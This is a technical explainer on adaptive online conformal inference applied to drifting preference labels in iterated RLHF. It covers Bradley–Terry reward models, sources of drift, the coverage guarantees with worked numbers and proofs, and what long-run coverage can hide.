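# Adaptive online conformal inference for drifting preference distributions

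## Preference labels, rounds of training and prediction sets

Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that turn a model's single best guess into a set of candidate answers, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right one. The ordinary version assumes that past and future data behave alike. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) introduced a version for data that change over time, which makes the sets larger or smaller in response to each observed outcome. Such data arise in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train language models on people's judgments of which answers are better. A conformal method can help developers decide which judgments to leave to a model and which to send to a person.

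### Comparisons and the Bradley–Terry model

RLHF uses comparisons in which a person reads a prompt with two answers, A and B, and chooses the one they prefer. The chosen answer is the preference label. Developers collect these choices because the goal is hard to write down. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method to problems of this sort, where people have preferences that they often cannot put into words.

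Developers then fit a reward model to the labels. This is usually a language model too. It takes a prompt and one answer and returns a single number, the reward, which should be higher for answers that people like more. The standard way to get from two rewards to a prediction about a person's choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

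If A has reward 2.0 and B has reward 0.6, the gap is 1.4 and the formula gives A a probability of about 0.8. Only the gap matters, so adding ten to both rewards changes nothing. Swapping the answers flips the sign of the gap, and because σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1, the probabilities of A and B always sum to 1. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for measuring uncertainty in reward models, uses the same formula and gives the usual training loss, in which each comparison contributes −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). If the model gives A a probability of 0.8, the loss is 0.22 when the person picks A and 1.61 when the person picks B. Fitting the model means choosing the parameters that minimize the average loss.

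Some reward models take both answers as input together and return the probability directly. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) built one of each kind for Meta's chat characters. The difference hardly matters for conformal prediction, which only needs the reward model to give a probability for each label.

The formula does not include time. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, point out that standard methods therefore treat real changes in preferences as noise and give old labels the same weight as new ones. Their method lets the reward depend on the date and gives older comparisons less weight when fitting. In their tests, which use simulated drift, the method is meant to follow such changes. It should help a model keep its predictions current with labellers' preferences, but it does not limit how often those predictions will be wrong.

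### One round of RLHF

A developer could collect labels once, fit one reward model and stop. In the iterated form the work goes in rounds. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes a version that comes down to four steps:

1. The developers draw prompts and sample two answers to each from the current policy, which is the language model that they are training.
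2. People choose between the answers, and the new comparisons join those from earlier rounds.
3. The developers refit the reward model on the enlarged collection.
4. They train the policy to produce answers with high reward. The next round samples from this new policy.

Step 4 needs a brake. The reward model is only a stand-in for people's judgment, and a policy under strong enough optimisation will find answers that earn high rewards without being good. Developers therefore subtract a penalty from the reward, and train the policy to maximise

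average reward − β × KL(policy, reference policy).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from that of a reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty on that movement. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) uses this kind of penalty to keep the policy near its starting point. The penalty slows changes in the policy's answers but does not limit changes in the labellers' preferences.

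*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a cycle of training the best available policy and using it to collect the next comparisons from crowd workers, repeated indefinitely with a newly trained model each time. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), early projects typically repeated this cycle weekly. Nie and colleagues developed 15 versions of their model between January 2024 and September 2025, and the later ones served users of Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Language models now supply some of the preference labels that people once supplied, though Lambert reports that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

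Within a round, comparisons arrive one after another while the policy and the reward model stay fixed. Between rounds, both models change abruptly. A conformal method has to handle these abrupt changes as well as the slow changes within a round.

### Three sources of drift

Drift is any change over time in the joint distribution of comparisons and preference labels. That distribution is the product of how often each comparison comes up, which the policy affects, and how likely each label is given that comparison, which depends on the labellers, their instructions and their preferences.

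**The policy produces new kinds of answers.** Suppose that first-round answers are a paragraph long and labellers tend to favour the fuller of the two. The reward model learns this pattern, and training pushes the policy toward longer answers. By the third round both answers run to two pages, and labellers have to choose between them on other grounds, such as accuracy. Their preferences have not changed, but the first reward model had no comparisons of this kind in its training data. The central point of *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) is that the current policy generates the reward model's training distribution, so that distribution cannot stay fixed. Sampling from the newest policy helps, and *RLHF Workflow* (2024) attributes this partly to the unfamiliar answers that fresh comparisons add to the training data. But the reward model reflects those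 answers only after it is refitted, and training then changes the policy again.

**The labellers or their instructions change.** At Meta, Nie and colleagues asked their annotators the same two core questions throughout, but revised others as the product gained image generation and as they noticed failures that needed a targeted fix. An annotator who is asked a different question may well choose differently between the same two answers. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) counts the choice of annotators and the wording of their instructions among a designer's decisions. The designer can change either at any time. This kind of drift can also happen without any decision. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) models how crowd workers' reliability changes over a session in which each worker labels 200 images in a row.

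**People's preferences themselves change.** Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney, and repeated some of the pairs with the same people in later sessions. A participant might at first favour the patient with more years of life to gain, then, after thinking about it, favour the one who has waited longer. The label would then reverse even though the pair and the question had not changed.

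Keswani and colleagues distinguish a considered change of mind from inattention. The distinction matters here because inattention causes drift only when its rate changes. A labeller who carelessly answers one time in ten, at a steady rate, adds noise to the labels but doesn't change their distribution over time.

These sources can overlap. Son and colleagues list new information, social influence and a change in the demographics of the people asked as causes of preference drift, but the demographic change could equally count as a change of labellers. Labels alone cannot always show which source is responsible. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, lists distribution shift from the policy separately from annotator mistakes and from questions with no single correct preference, rightly, because the remedies differ. New kinds of answers require new comparisons, while confused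 labellers need better guidelines. When people have changed their minds, the developer has to decide whose judgments the system should follow, and from what period.

### Scores, thresholds and prediction sets

Conformal prediction first gives every candidate label a score that measures how badly the label fits the model's prediction. Here the score is one minus the label's predicted probability. The reward is a separate quantity that belongs to an answer and is higher for better answers. The prediction set contains every label whose score is at or below a threshold, q.

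Take a comparison in which the reward model gives A probability 0.8 and B probability 0.2. The score of A is 0.2 and the score of B is 0.8. What the set contains then depends on the threshold:

| Threshold q | Prediction set | What the system does | When it counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | {A} | acts on A | if the person prefers B |
| 0.85 | {A, B} | asks a person | never |
| 0.1 | empty | asks a person | always |

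A miss occurs when the observed label lies outside the prediction set. The method is set to approach a target miss rate, α, which is 0.1 in the examples.

The third column goes beyond conformal prediction itself. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) notes that some further mechanism has to turn a prediction set into a single action. One possibility is to show the set to an expert. *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams* (Babbar, Bhatt and Weller, 2022) combines this with deferral, giving experts a prediction set for some cases and leaving the others to them entirely. A short list is useful to an expert when there are many possible labels, but it is not much use when there are only two, since a set containing both A and B rules nothing out.

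Escalation means passing a judgment to a person instead of acting on the model's prediction, and the size of the prediction set determines when to do it. The system acts alone if the set contains one label and asks a person if it contains two. An empty set needs its own rule, and the cautious one is also to ask, since the system has no label to act on.

Empty sets and two-label sets both reflect uncertainty about which label is correct. The scores of A and B sum to 1, so the smaller is at most 0.5 and the larger is at least 0.5. If q is 0.5 or more, the set always contains at least one label, and comparisons near fifty-fifty produce two-label sets. If q is below 0.5, the set can never contain both labels, and those same comparisons produce empty sets. At q = 0.1, for example, the system acts only when the model gives one label a probability of at least 0.9.

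Empty sets and two-label sets are both escalated to a person, but an empty set always counts as a miss and a two-label set never does, whatever the person answers. A miss therefore doesn't always mean that the system acted wrongly, and the miss rate is not the error rate of the judgments on which the system acted alone.

### Exchangeability and the split conformal guarantee

The remaining problem is to choose q so that misses occur at most 10% of the time. Ordinary conformal prediction solves it by assuming only that the data points are exchangeable, meaning that every reordering of the sequence has the same joint distribution. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, stress that exchangeable data points all have the same distribution but need not be independent. For example, names drawn from a hat without replacement are exchangeable, although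 each draw affects the next.

The split conformal method uses two separate bodies of data. The developer fits the reward model on one and keeps the other, n labelled comparisons, for calibration. For each calibration comparison the developer computes the score of the label that the person actually chose, and sorts the n scores from smallest to largest. The threshold q is the k-th smallest, where

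k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up to a whole number.

If n = 999 and α = 0.1, then k = 900. If the 900th smallest score is 0.6, then q = 0.6, and the prediction set for the comparison above is {A}.

The proof is short. Add the next comparison to the 999, and consider the score of the label that the person will choose in it. If all 1,000 comparisons are exchangeable, so are their scores, because the same fixed reward model produced every one of them. Suppose for simplicity that no two scores are equal. Then the new score is equally likely to be the smallest of the 1,000, the second smallest, and so on up to the largest. It is at or below q exactly when fewer than 900 of the calibration scores lie below it, which means exactly when its rank among the 1,000 is 900 or better. The probability of that is 900/1,000. In general,

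P(the prediction set contains the label) = k / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

Ties can only raise the probability. Rounding up can raise it too, by less than 1/(n + 1).

The "+ 1" accounts for the new comparison. With 100 calibration comparisons, a developer takes the 91st smallest score and gets a probability of 91/101. Without the "+ 1", the developer would take the 90th and get 90/101, slightly below the target. If there are fewer than nine calibration comparisons, k is larger than n, so no calibration score is high enough to serve as the threshold, and the method has to keep both labels every time.

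The guarantee does not depend on how good the reward model is. A model that gives every answer probability 0.5 produces only scores of 0.5, so q is 0.5 and every set contains both labels. The guarantee still holds, but a person makes every judgment. A better reward model produces more single-label sets at the same target.

The calibration labels have to be separate from the training labels. A model usually fits its training labels better than new ones, so the training labels' scores are too low to be typical. A threshold set from those scores would be too low, and misses would exceed 10%.

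### How drift breaks the guarantee

The coverage guarantee depends on the new score being equally likely to take any rank. Suppose the calibration comparisons come from the first round, the threshold q is 0.6, and the developer keeps this threshold in later rounds.

The policy changes first. It almost never produced two-page answers in round one but usually does by round three, so the order of the comparisons now carries information and they are not exchangeable. The reward model may still reward length, while labellers shown two long answers often prefer the more concise one, so their choices get high nonconformity scores. If a quarter of the new scores are above the threshold of 0.6, the miss rate is 25%, regardless of the rate expected from the calibration data.

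A change of instructions can do the same, even without new answers. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.8 to A, the friendlier of two answers, and new guidelines put accuracy before friendliness. Labellers who used to pick A now often pick B, which has a score of 0.8 and lies outside the prediction set. A change in the labellers' own values has the same effect. In both cases the prompts and answers may be unchanged, so the problem can be detected only from new labels, not from the text alone.

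Drift removes the reason to expect a miss rate of 10%, and the actual rate can fall as well as rise. If the new comparisons are easier for the model, the old threshold is too high, misses fall below 10%, and the system may ask people to make judgments that it could have made alone.

The obvious remedy is to recalibrate with new labels in every round. This is sound within a round if the policy, the labellers and their preferences stay fixed, because the comparisons sampled in that round are then exchangeable. But the developer must keep the calibration labels out of the data used to refit the reward model, in this round and later ones, so each round uses up labels that could have gone into training. The calibration also lags, because its labels compare answers from the current policy, while the refitted reward model judges answers from the next one.

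Gibbs and Candès discuss two other fixes from earlier work. The first weights each calibration point by how much more common such points have become. It requires a good estimate of those weights, and the chance of each label, given the comparison, must stay the same. It might therefore handle drift from the policy, but it cannot handle new labeling instructions or labelers changing their minds. The second sets one cautious threshold that works for every shift up to a certain size. The developer has to choose that size in advance, and it is hard to see how they could do so for rounds that nobody has run yet.

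Suppose the developer makes no assumptions about the sequence of comparisons and labels. They may come in any order and from any source, even from an adversary who sees each prediction set before choosing the label and answers B whenever the set is {A}. Under those conditions, no method can guarantee 90% coverage of the next comparison unless it gives up single-label sets almost entirely. A guarantee about the share of misses over the whole sequence may still be possible, because a method can move the threshold after each miss to make the next one harder to produce.

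## The adaptive update and why its long-run guarantee holds

Adaptive conformal inference adjusts its prediction sets with a one-line update rule. Its guarantee about the long-run share of misses follows from summing the updates and requires no assumption about how the comparisons and labels are generated.

### From the level to the threshold

Split conformal prediction reads its threshold off the sorted calibration scores at a position that α determines. For α = 0.1 that is roughly the 90th percentile. In their original method, Gibbs and Candès replace the fixed α with a working level that changes from one comparison to the next:

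new level = old level + η × (α − miss).

Here "miss" is 1 if the latest outcome was a miss and 0 if not, and η is the step size. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.005, a first miss lowers the working level from 0.1 to 0.0955, which moves the threshold from the 90th percentile of the calibration scores to the 90.45th. Gibbs and Candès also tried responding to a weighted average of recent misses instead of the latest outcome alone. The level moved more smoothly, but the results were almost identical, so they kept the simpler rule.

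Much of the later work drops the level and moves the threshold itself:

new q = old q + η × (miss − α).

The sign inside the brackets changes because a higher threshold gives a larger set, while a higher level gives a smaller one. *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani, 2023) shows that the 2021 rule is a special case of this one, with the same update applied to each score's position among the earlier scores instead of to the score itself. The threshold form is easier to follow and needs no calibration set, so everything below uses it.

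With the example values, a miss raises the threshold q by 0.0045 and any other outcome lowers it by 0.0005, so nine decreases cancel one increase. The threshold therefore returns to its starting value only if exactly a tenth of the outcomes so far were misses.

### Five updates by hand

Suppose q starts at 0.6 and five comparisons arrive.

| Comparison | q before | Model's probability of A | Prediction set | Person prefers | Miss | q after |
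|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6000 | 0.800 | {A} | A | 0 | 0.5995 |
| 2 | 0.5995 | 0.700 | {A} | B | 1 | 0.6040 |
| 3 | 0.6040 | 0.398 | {A, B} | A | 0 | 0.6035 |
| 4 | 0.6035 | 0.900 | {A} | A | 0 | 0.6030 |
| 5 | 0.6030 | 0.250 | {B} | B | 0 | 0.6025 |

In the second comparison, B's score of 0.7 is above the threshold q, so the person's choice of B is a miss and q goes up. This small rise changes the third prediction set, where A has a score of 0.602. At the new threshold of 0.6040, the set holds both labels, so the system asks the person. At the starting threshold of 0.6, the set would have held only B, and the system would have acted on B although the person preferred A.

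The five updates add up to 0.0045 − 4 × 0.0005 = 0.0025, which is the difference between the last threshold and the first. The order of the outcomes does not affect this sum, so one miss among five outcomes takes q from 0.6 to 0.6025 whether the miss comes first or last. Although each update uses only the latest outcome, the threshold is therefore a running total of misses relative to the target.

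### The update as a step on the pinball loss

There is a second way to arrive at the same rule. Suppose someone wants q to sit at the 90th percentile of the scores, and pays a penalty after each comparison according to how far q was from the score s of the observed label. The quantile loss, also called the pinball loss, charges

(1 − α) × (s − q) if s is above q, and α × (q − s) if it is not.

With α = 0.1, the loss is 0.9 times the distance between the threshold and the score if the threshold is too low, and 0.1 times that distance if it is too high. If the threshold q is 0.6, a score of 0.7 gives a loss of 0.09 and a score of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.01.

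This asymmetric loss has its lowest average at the 90th percentile. Raising q slightly increases the loss at a rate of 0.1 for every score at or below q and decreases it at a rate of 0.9 for every score above q. The two effects balance when nine scores lie at or below q for each one above, so no small move in either direction lowers the average loss.

Gradient descent lowers a loss by moving against its slope. As a function of q, the pinball loss has slope −0.9 after a miss and +0.1 otherwise. Subtracting η times the slope from q raises it by 0.0045 after a miss and lowers it by 0.0005 otherwise, which is the adaptive update. The loss has a kink where q equals the score, and any slope from −0.9 to +0.1 is admissible there. A step that uses one of these slopes is called a subgradient step. The adaptive update uses +0.1, because a label whose score equals the threshold stays in the set.

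The slope is the same however far the score is from q. With q at 0.6, a score of 0.61 and a score of 0.99 both move it to 0.6045, although in the second case the model had given the person's choice a probability of only 0.01. The update therefore doesn't depend on how badly the model erred, but because every miss moves q by the same amount, the sum of the updates counts misses.

Gibbs and Candès mention the link to gradient descent only briefly, in an appendix. The standard theory of gradient descent methods bounds regret, the total loss minus the loss of the best single level chosen in hindsight. When the data drift, even the best single level may be poor, so a small regret would not show that the method had adapted to the drift. Gibbs and Candès prove their guarantee with a different, shorter argument.

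### The proof

The proof assumes that every score and the starting threshold lie between 0 and 1. It first shows that the threshold cannot move far outside this range, then adds up the updates.

**The threshold stays between −αη and 1 + (1 − α)η.** With the example values the limits are −0.0005 and 1.0045.

The threshold q never gets above 1 + (1 − α)η. It rises only after a miss, and a miss is impossible when q is 1 or more, because no score exceeds q and the set holds both labels. Every rise therefore starts from a threshold below 1 and adds (1 − α)η.

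The lower limit follows from a similar argument. The threshold q falls only when the set contains the observed label. If q is below 0, every score exceeds it, so the set is empty and must miss the label. Every fall therefore starts from a threshold of 0 or more. Each fall subtracts αη, so the threshold never drops below −αη.

*Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives the limits for the threshold and also covers step sizes that change over time. Gibbs and Candès proved the corresponding limits for their working level.

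**Adding up the updates bounds the misses.** Let M be the number of misses in the first T comparisons. Each comparison changes q by η × (miss − α), so over all T of them

final q − starting q = η × (M − αT).

Dividing both sides by ηT gives

M/T − α = (final q − starting q) / (ηT).

The left side is the gap between the actual share of misses and the target. On the right, both thresholds lie in an interval that runs from −αη to 1 + (1 − α)η, and the length of that interval is 1 + η. They cannot differ by more than this, so

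|M/T − α| ≤ (1 + η) / (ηT).

As T grows, the right side shrinks to zero, so the share of misses approaches α. The proof doesn't use probability, so the bound holds for every sequence of comparisons and labels.

### What the bound amounts to in numbers

For η = 0.005, the bound is (1.005 / 0.005) / T = 201 / T. After 1,000 comparisons, the share of misses can differ from 10% by up to 20.1 percentage points, so there could be as many as 301 misses where the target is 100. After 10,000 comparisons, the margin is 2.01 points, so the share must lie between 7.99% and 12.01%. The margin falls to one point after about 20,100 comparisons. For the first 223 comparisons, the bound holds even if every outcome is a miss.

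*The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) expresses the bound as a count, with the number of misses never differing from αT by more than (1 + η)/η. In the running example, that is at most 201 misses above or below αT, however long the sequence. The gap shrinks as a percentage only because this fixed limit is divided by a larger number of comparisons.

The worst case is close to this figure. Suppose q starts at 0 and the reward model gives almost no probability to whatever the person chooses. Each miss raises q by 0.0045, so it takes 223 misses in a row before the threshold passes 1 and the set must hold both labels. A tenth of 223 is 22.3, which leaves a surplus of 200.7. Gibbs and Candès similarly argue that nobody can improve the bound for their own version much without assuming something about how good the starting point is, since the best level may lie as far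 from it as the range allows.

Knowing the starting point narrows the bound. From q = 0.6 the threshold can rise by at most 0.4045 and fall by at most 0.6005, so the surplus is at most 80.9 misses and the shortfall at most 120.1. After 10,000 comparisons the share of misses must then lie between about 8.80% and 10.81%. The equation before the final bound is more informative because it is exact. If q has gone from 0.6 to 0.7 over 1,000 comparisons, a developer can calculate from the two thresholds, without any other record, that there were 120 misses.

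The bound also applies to any run of T consecutive comparisons, because the threshold lies in the same interval at the start and end of the run. In the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues, this is a step toward the general result. For RLHF, the bound means that a round of 10,000 comparisons has between 799 and 1,201 misses, whatever happened in earlier rounds.

This holds if the developer carries the threshold over from one round to the next. Resetting it to 0.6 at the start of each round would preserve the bound within rounds, but the surpluses could then add up. Over 15 rounds with resets, the general bound allows a surplus of 15 × 201 = 3,015 misses, compared with 201 without resets. There may still be good reasons to reset despite the looser bound, for example if a new reward model's scores are so different that the old threshold is plainly wrong for it.

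### What the proof does not assume

The argument does not require the comparisons to be independent, exchangeable or even random. The guarantee therefore holds under all three sources of drift, and the developer does not need to know which of them is present.

As with split conformal prediction, the guarantee holds even if the reward model is poor. With the earlier model that gives every answer a probability of 0.5, the set holds both labels while the threshold q is at least 0.5, and q falls slowly. Once q drops below 0.5, the set is empty, which counts as a miss, and q rises by 0.0045. Nine two-label sets follow, then another empty one, so the miss rate is exactly 10%. But no set ever contains just one label, so a person still makes every judgment.

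The argument uses only the range of the scores, so the score function can change at any time. The developer may refit the reward model after each round, or after each comparison, and keep the same running threshold. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) uses this freedom to change how the method constructs its residuals and prediction sets. It does not change how the level is updated, so the long-run guarantee still holds.

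The developer also no longer has to keep calibration labels out of training. In the threshold form, the system can use each label to check whether the current prediction set missed it, and then add the label to the training data for the next reward model. The system must fix each prediction set before it sees the label.

Finally, the person or process supplying the labels may react to the prediction sets. Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.8 every time, and an adversary answers B whenever the set is {A}. Starting from a threshold of q = 0.6, the adversary causes 45 misses in a row, which raise q to 0.8025. B has a score of 0.8, so the set now holds both labels and no answer can be a miss. After six such comparisons q falls to 0.7995, the set shrinks to {A}, and the adversary causes another miss. That miss raises q to 0.8040, and the next nine sets hold both labels. From then on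 the adversary causes one miss in every ten comparisons, but those misses are also the only comparisons on which the system acts alone.

### What the proof requires

**The update needs the outcome of every comparison**, because the sum counts misses only if each comparison contributes its term. Gibbs and Candès restrict their method to settings where the outcome appears at every step, and they list outcomes that arrive late or in large batches as open problems. Both are common when developers collect preference labels. A harder problem is that a system that acts on single-label sets on its own never collects the labels that would show whether those sets missed.

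**The scores have to be bounded.** One minus a probability always lies between 0 and 1, so the condition holds here. It would not hold for a score based directly on rewards, such as the rejected answer's reward minus the chosen answer's, which has no upper limit. A model could then become wrong by ever larger margins. If each observed label's score was more than 0.0045 above the last, the threshold would never catch up and every outcome could be a miss.

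The developer does not need to know the bound to run the update, as Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani point out, because the steps do not depend on it. A narrower range also gives a better guarantee. If the reward model never gives a label a probability below 0.05 or above 0.95, and q starts between those values, the same proof gives 0.905 / 0.005 = 181 instead of 201. The original level form avoids the problem of unbounded scores by using ranks, which always lie between 0 and 1. But the level can drift below 0 or above 1, and the method then has to output every possible label or none, even when a moderate set would have been enough. When the outcome is a number, such as tomorrow's temperature, "every possible label" means an infinitely long interval.

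**The system must be able to return both labels or neither.** The proof relies on a very high threshold producing a full set, which rules out a miss, and a very low threshold producing an empty set, which guarantees one. If the developer has a fixed number of human judgments and makes the system act on its best guess once they run out, a very high threshold no longer prevents misses, and the upper bound on the number of misses fails.

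Empty sets always count as misses, which keeps q from falling without limit. Suppose the developer replaces each of them with the model's preferred label, to avoid the miss and the need to ask a person. An easy stretch of 10,000 comparisons without a miss would then take q from 0.6 down to −4.4. If preferences then changed, and people consistently rejected choices to which the model gave a probability of 0.8, q would need 1,156 misses in a row to climb to 0.8 and produce a two-label set. The average miss rate since the beginning would still look acceptable, but the bound for each separate stretch would no longer hold.

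A floor at q = 0 would fix this. The number of misses in any stretch could still exceed the target by at most 201, but it could fall short by any amount. A developer who worries only about too many misses may well prefer this. The guarantee would differ from the theorem's, however, because the share of misses need no longer approach 10%.

### Two experiments from 2021

Gibbs and Candès tested the level form on two real datasets, with a target miss rate of 0.1 and a step size of 0.005. On both, they compared it with a method that held the level fixed at 0.1.

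The first experiment predicted the volatility of stock prices, defined as the square of the daily return, using GARCH(1,1), a standard economic model in which today's variance depends on yesterday's variance and yesterday's squared return. Each day, the model was refitted to the previous 1,250 trading days, about five years, and the quantiles of the scores were computed from a window of the same length. The score was the error of the forecast divided by the forecast.

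Both methods used this daily refitting and recalibration, so any difference between them came from the adaptive level. Because it was recalibrated daily, the fixed method was a stronger baseline than a threshold set once and never updated, and was closer to recalibrating in every RLHF round.

Gibbs and Candès measured coverage in moving windows of 500 trading days and compared the results with simulated sequences in which each day had an independent 10% chance of a miss. In a window of that length, chance alone typically shifts the miss rate by about 1.3 percentage points. The adaptive method's coverage stayed within the variation of the simulated sequences, while the fixed method's coverage was far from its target for long periods. The fixed method failed to cover the volatility of the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

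They examined 12 stocks and indices, and the adaptive method did well on all of them. The main text includes four, chosen because the fixed method had clearly failed on them, and the appendix includes the other eight. The four examples illustrate how recalibration alone can fail, but we can't use them to estimate how often it does.

The theorem is too weak to explain results this good. Over a 500-day window, it guarantees only that the miss rate is within about 40 percentage points of the target. The steady coverage depended on how these particular data moved. Gibbs and Candès prove tighter results for a simplified setting where a hidden state of the environment changes at random and the scoring model stays fixed. The miss rate then concentrates around the target if the ideal level shifts little from one step to the next. Gibbs and Candès don't expect these assumptions to hold exactly anywhere,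 and iterated RLHF violates the fixed-model assumption every time developers refit the reward model.

The choice of score also visibly affected coverage. When Gibbs and Candès used the plain forecast error, without dividing it by the forecast, the adaptive method's coverage swung much more widely around 90%. Large errors are normal in turbulent markets, so the plain score has different distributions in calm and turbulent periods, and the level has to keep adjusting. Dividing by the forecast removes much of this difference. A larger step size partly made up for the worse score, but it reduced stability by an amount that depends on how fast the threshold should move. The long-run guarantee is the same for either score. For preference labels, this suggests that a reward model whose probabilities mean much the same thing from round to round will give steadier coverage than one whose confidence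 jumps at every refit.

The second experiment used the 2020 US presidential election. On election night, *The Washington Post* had published predictions of county vote totals, using a conformal method that starts from estimated quantiles instead of a single forecast. Gibbs and Candès rebuilt the core of this method and used matching data for 3,111 counties to predict the number of votes for Joe Biden in each. The predictors were the 2016 Democratic vote and figures on ethnicity, age, sex, income and education. Predictions began once 500 counties had reported. For each new county, they randomly assigned three quarters of the counties seen so far to fitting the model and the rest to calibration.

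Eastern counties tend to finish reporting before western ones, and small rural counties before large cities. Gibbs and Candès reproduced the east-to-west pattern by ordering counties by time zone, from Eastern to Hawaiian, and randomly within each zone. The votes were real, but this ordering made the drift partly artificial and cleaner than it would have been on the actual night.

In windows of 300 counties, the fixed method's coverage fell well below 90% when the count moved into a new time zone. The adaptive method stayed near 90% throughout, again with deviations similar to those of independent random misses. Of everything in the two experiments, the move between time zones most resembles the start of a new RLHF round, when the kind of case changes abruptly and the method has to use the labels that follow to recover. With only 2,611 predictions, the theorem would have allowed the overall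 miss rate to be off by up to 6.9 percentage points, but the method again did better than that.

Gibbs and Candès call for tests on a wider variety of shifts than these two. In both experiments, the outcome arrived after every prediction, regardless of the set's size. The prediction sets also had no effect on later share prices or vote counts, whereas a policy in RLHF trains on the same reward model whose scores define the sets.

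## What a correct long-run average can hide

A method can meet the target miss rate without using the reward model. For example, it can ignore the prompt and the answers and repeat a cycle in which it returns {A, B} for nine comparisons and the empty set for the tenth. Only the empty set misses, so every full cycle has a miss rate of exactly 10%. *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Bastani, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) describes this trick in a footnote and calls it "cheating". The trick beats the adaptive update by the standard of long-run coverage, because its count of misses is never more than 0.9 away from the target, while the adaptive update's can be off by as many as 201.

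It is also useless, because a person has to make every judgment. The adaptive update falls into the same cycle with a reward model that gives every answer a probability of 0.5, so the problem is not limited to methods designed to cheat.

Liang, Ren and Chen (2026) use a random version of the trick in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*. For each comparison, the method returns the empty set with probability 0.1 and both labels with probability 0.9. Before this random draw, the set has exactly a 90% chance of containing the person's choice, and after it the chance is either 100% or zero. Requiring 90% coverage at each comparison, instead of on average over time, would therefore not rule out this method as long as the probability includes the draw.

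### Coverage given the past

A stricter measure uses training-conditional coverage, which is the probability that the next prediction set contains the label, given all earlier comparisons and labels and any random numbers the method has drawn. For each comparison, Liang and colleagues take the absolute difference between this probability and the target of 0.9. They add up the expected differences over the whole sequence and call the total cumulative regret.

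Long-run coverage is averaged first and then compared with the 0.9 target, so errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose coverage given the past is 0.8 in half of the comparisons and 1.0 in the other half. The average is 0.9, which matches the target, but every comparison is off by 0.1. The average absolute gap is therefore 0.1, and the cumulative error after 10,000 comparisons is 1,000.

The coin-tossing method does worse. Its gap is 0.1 when it returns both labels and 0.9 when it returns neither, so the average gap is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the cumulative error after 10,000 comparisons is 1,800. Liang and colleagues prove only that the cumulative error is at least αT, or 1,000 here, but that is enough to show that it keeps growing in proportion to the number of comparisons even though long-run coverage is perfect.

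The implication does hold in one direction. The absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values, so

|average coverage − 0.9| ≤ cumulative error / T.

A method with a small cumulative error therefore has good long-run coverage too.

The stricter measure, unlike the adaptive method's guarantee, requires a probability distribution for the next comparison and label. Liang and colleagues assume that the data points are independent, though their distribution may change over time. Independence is doubtful across rounds of RLHF, because the labels from one round shape the policy that produces the answers in the next.

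Coverage given the past is also hard to measure, since each comparison yields only one outcome, a miss or no miss. Liang and colleagues could estimate it in simulations by drawing 500 fresh samples from the true distribution at each of 10,000 steps, but a developer would have to collect hundreds of labels for comparisons from the same moment. Moving windows, such as those that Gibbs and Candès used, need fewer labels but average over time again. If coverage alternated between 0.8 and 1.0 from one comparison to the next, the miss rate in a window of 500 would typically fluctuate by 1.26 percentage points. It would fluctuate by 1.34 points if every comparison independently had a 10% chance of a miss, and nobody could see the difference on a plot.

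The same simulations included the adaptive update with fixed step sizes of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. With large steps, the update accumulated substantial error even when the data did not drift, because the threshold kept jumping around the right value. Other algorithms can reduce this error, but the long-run guarantee gives no reason to prefer them.

### Runs of misses

The guarantee does not cover such movements. In *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction*, Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth (2025) describe the original proof as relying on two facts: the error in the miss rate is proportional to the size of the final threshold, and the threshold is bounded. The intermediate thresholds cancel in the sum.

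The limit of (1 + η)/η surplus misses, or 201, applies to every stretch of comparisons, so it still restricts how much misses can cluster. A stretch of 500 comparisons can have up to 251 misses (about half), and one of 2,000 can have up to 401 (about a fifth).

*Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting* (2024) derives its bound for a window by subtracting the total deviation at the start of the window from the total at the end, and bounding the two separately. In the running example, this would allow 402 extra misses, whereas comparing the thresholds directly allows 201. The paper also warns that such bounds may be uninformative for windows of a fixed length. This is the case for a batch of 200 comparisons, where the bound permits all 200 to be misses.

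The number of consecutive misses possible depends on the starting threshold. Suppose q starts at 0.8, so the system acts alone whenever the model gives one answer a probability above 0.8. Each miss adds 0.0045 to q. After 44 misses in a row, q is 0.998 and another miss is still possible. The 45th raises q to 1.0025, where a miss is impossible. The guarantee is therefore consistent with 45 consecutive misses. Because q stays above 0.5, none of these prediction sets is empty, so the system acts against the person's preference each time.

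If the next 405 comparisons pass without a miss, q returns to exactly 0.8, and the whole stretch has 45 misses in 450 comparisons, or 10%. The model's judgment need not improve for this to happen. For the first 205 of those 405 comparisons, the threshold is at or above 0.9, so the system asks a person about everything except the model's most confident predictions. If coverage given the past had been 90% at every step, 45 straight misses would have had a probability of one in 10^45.

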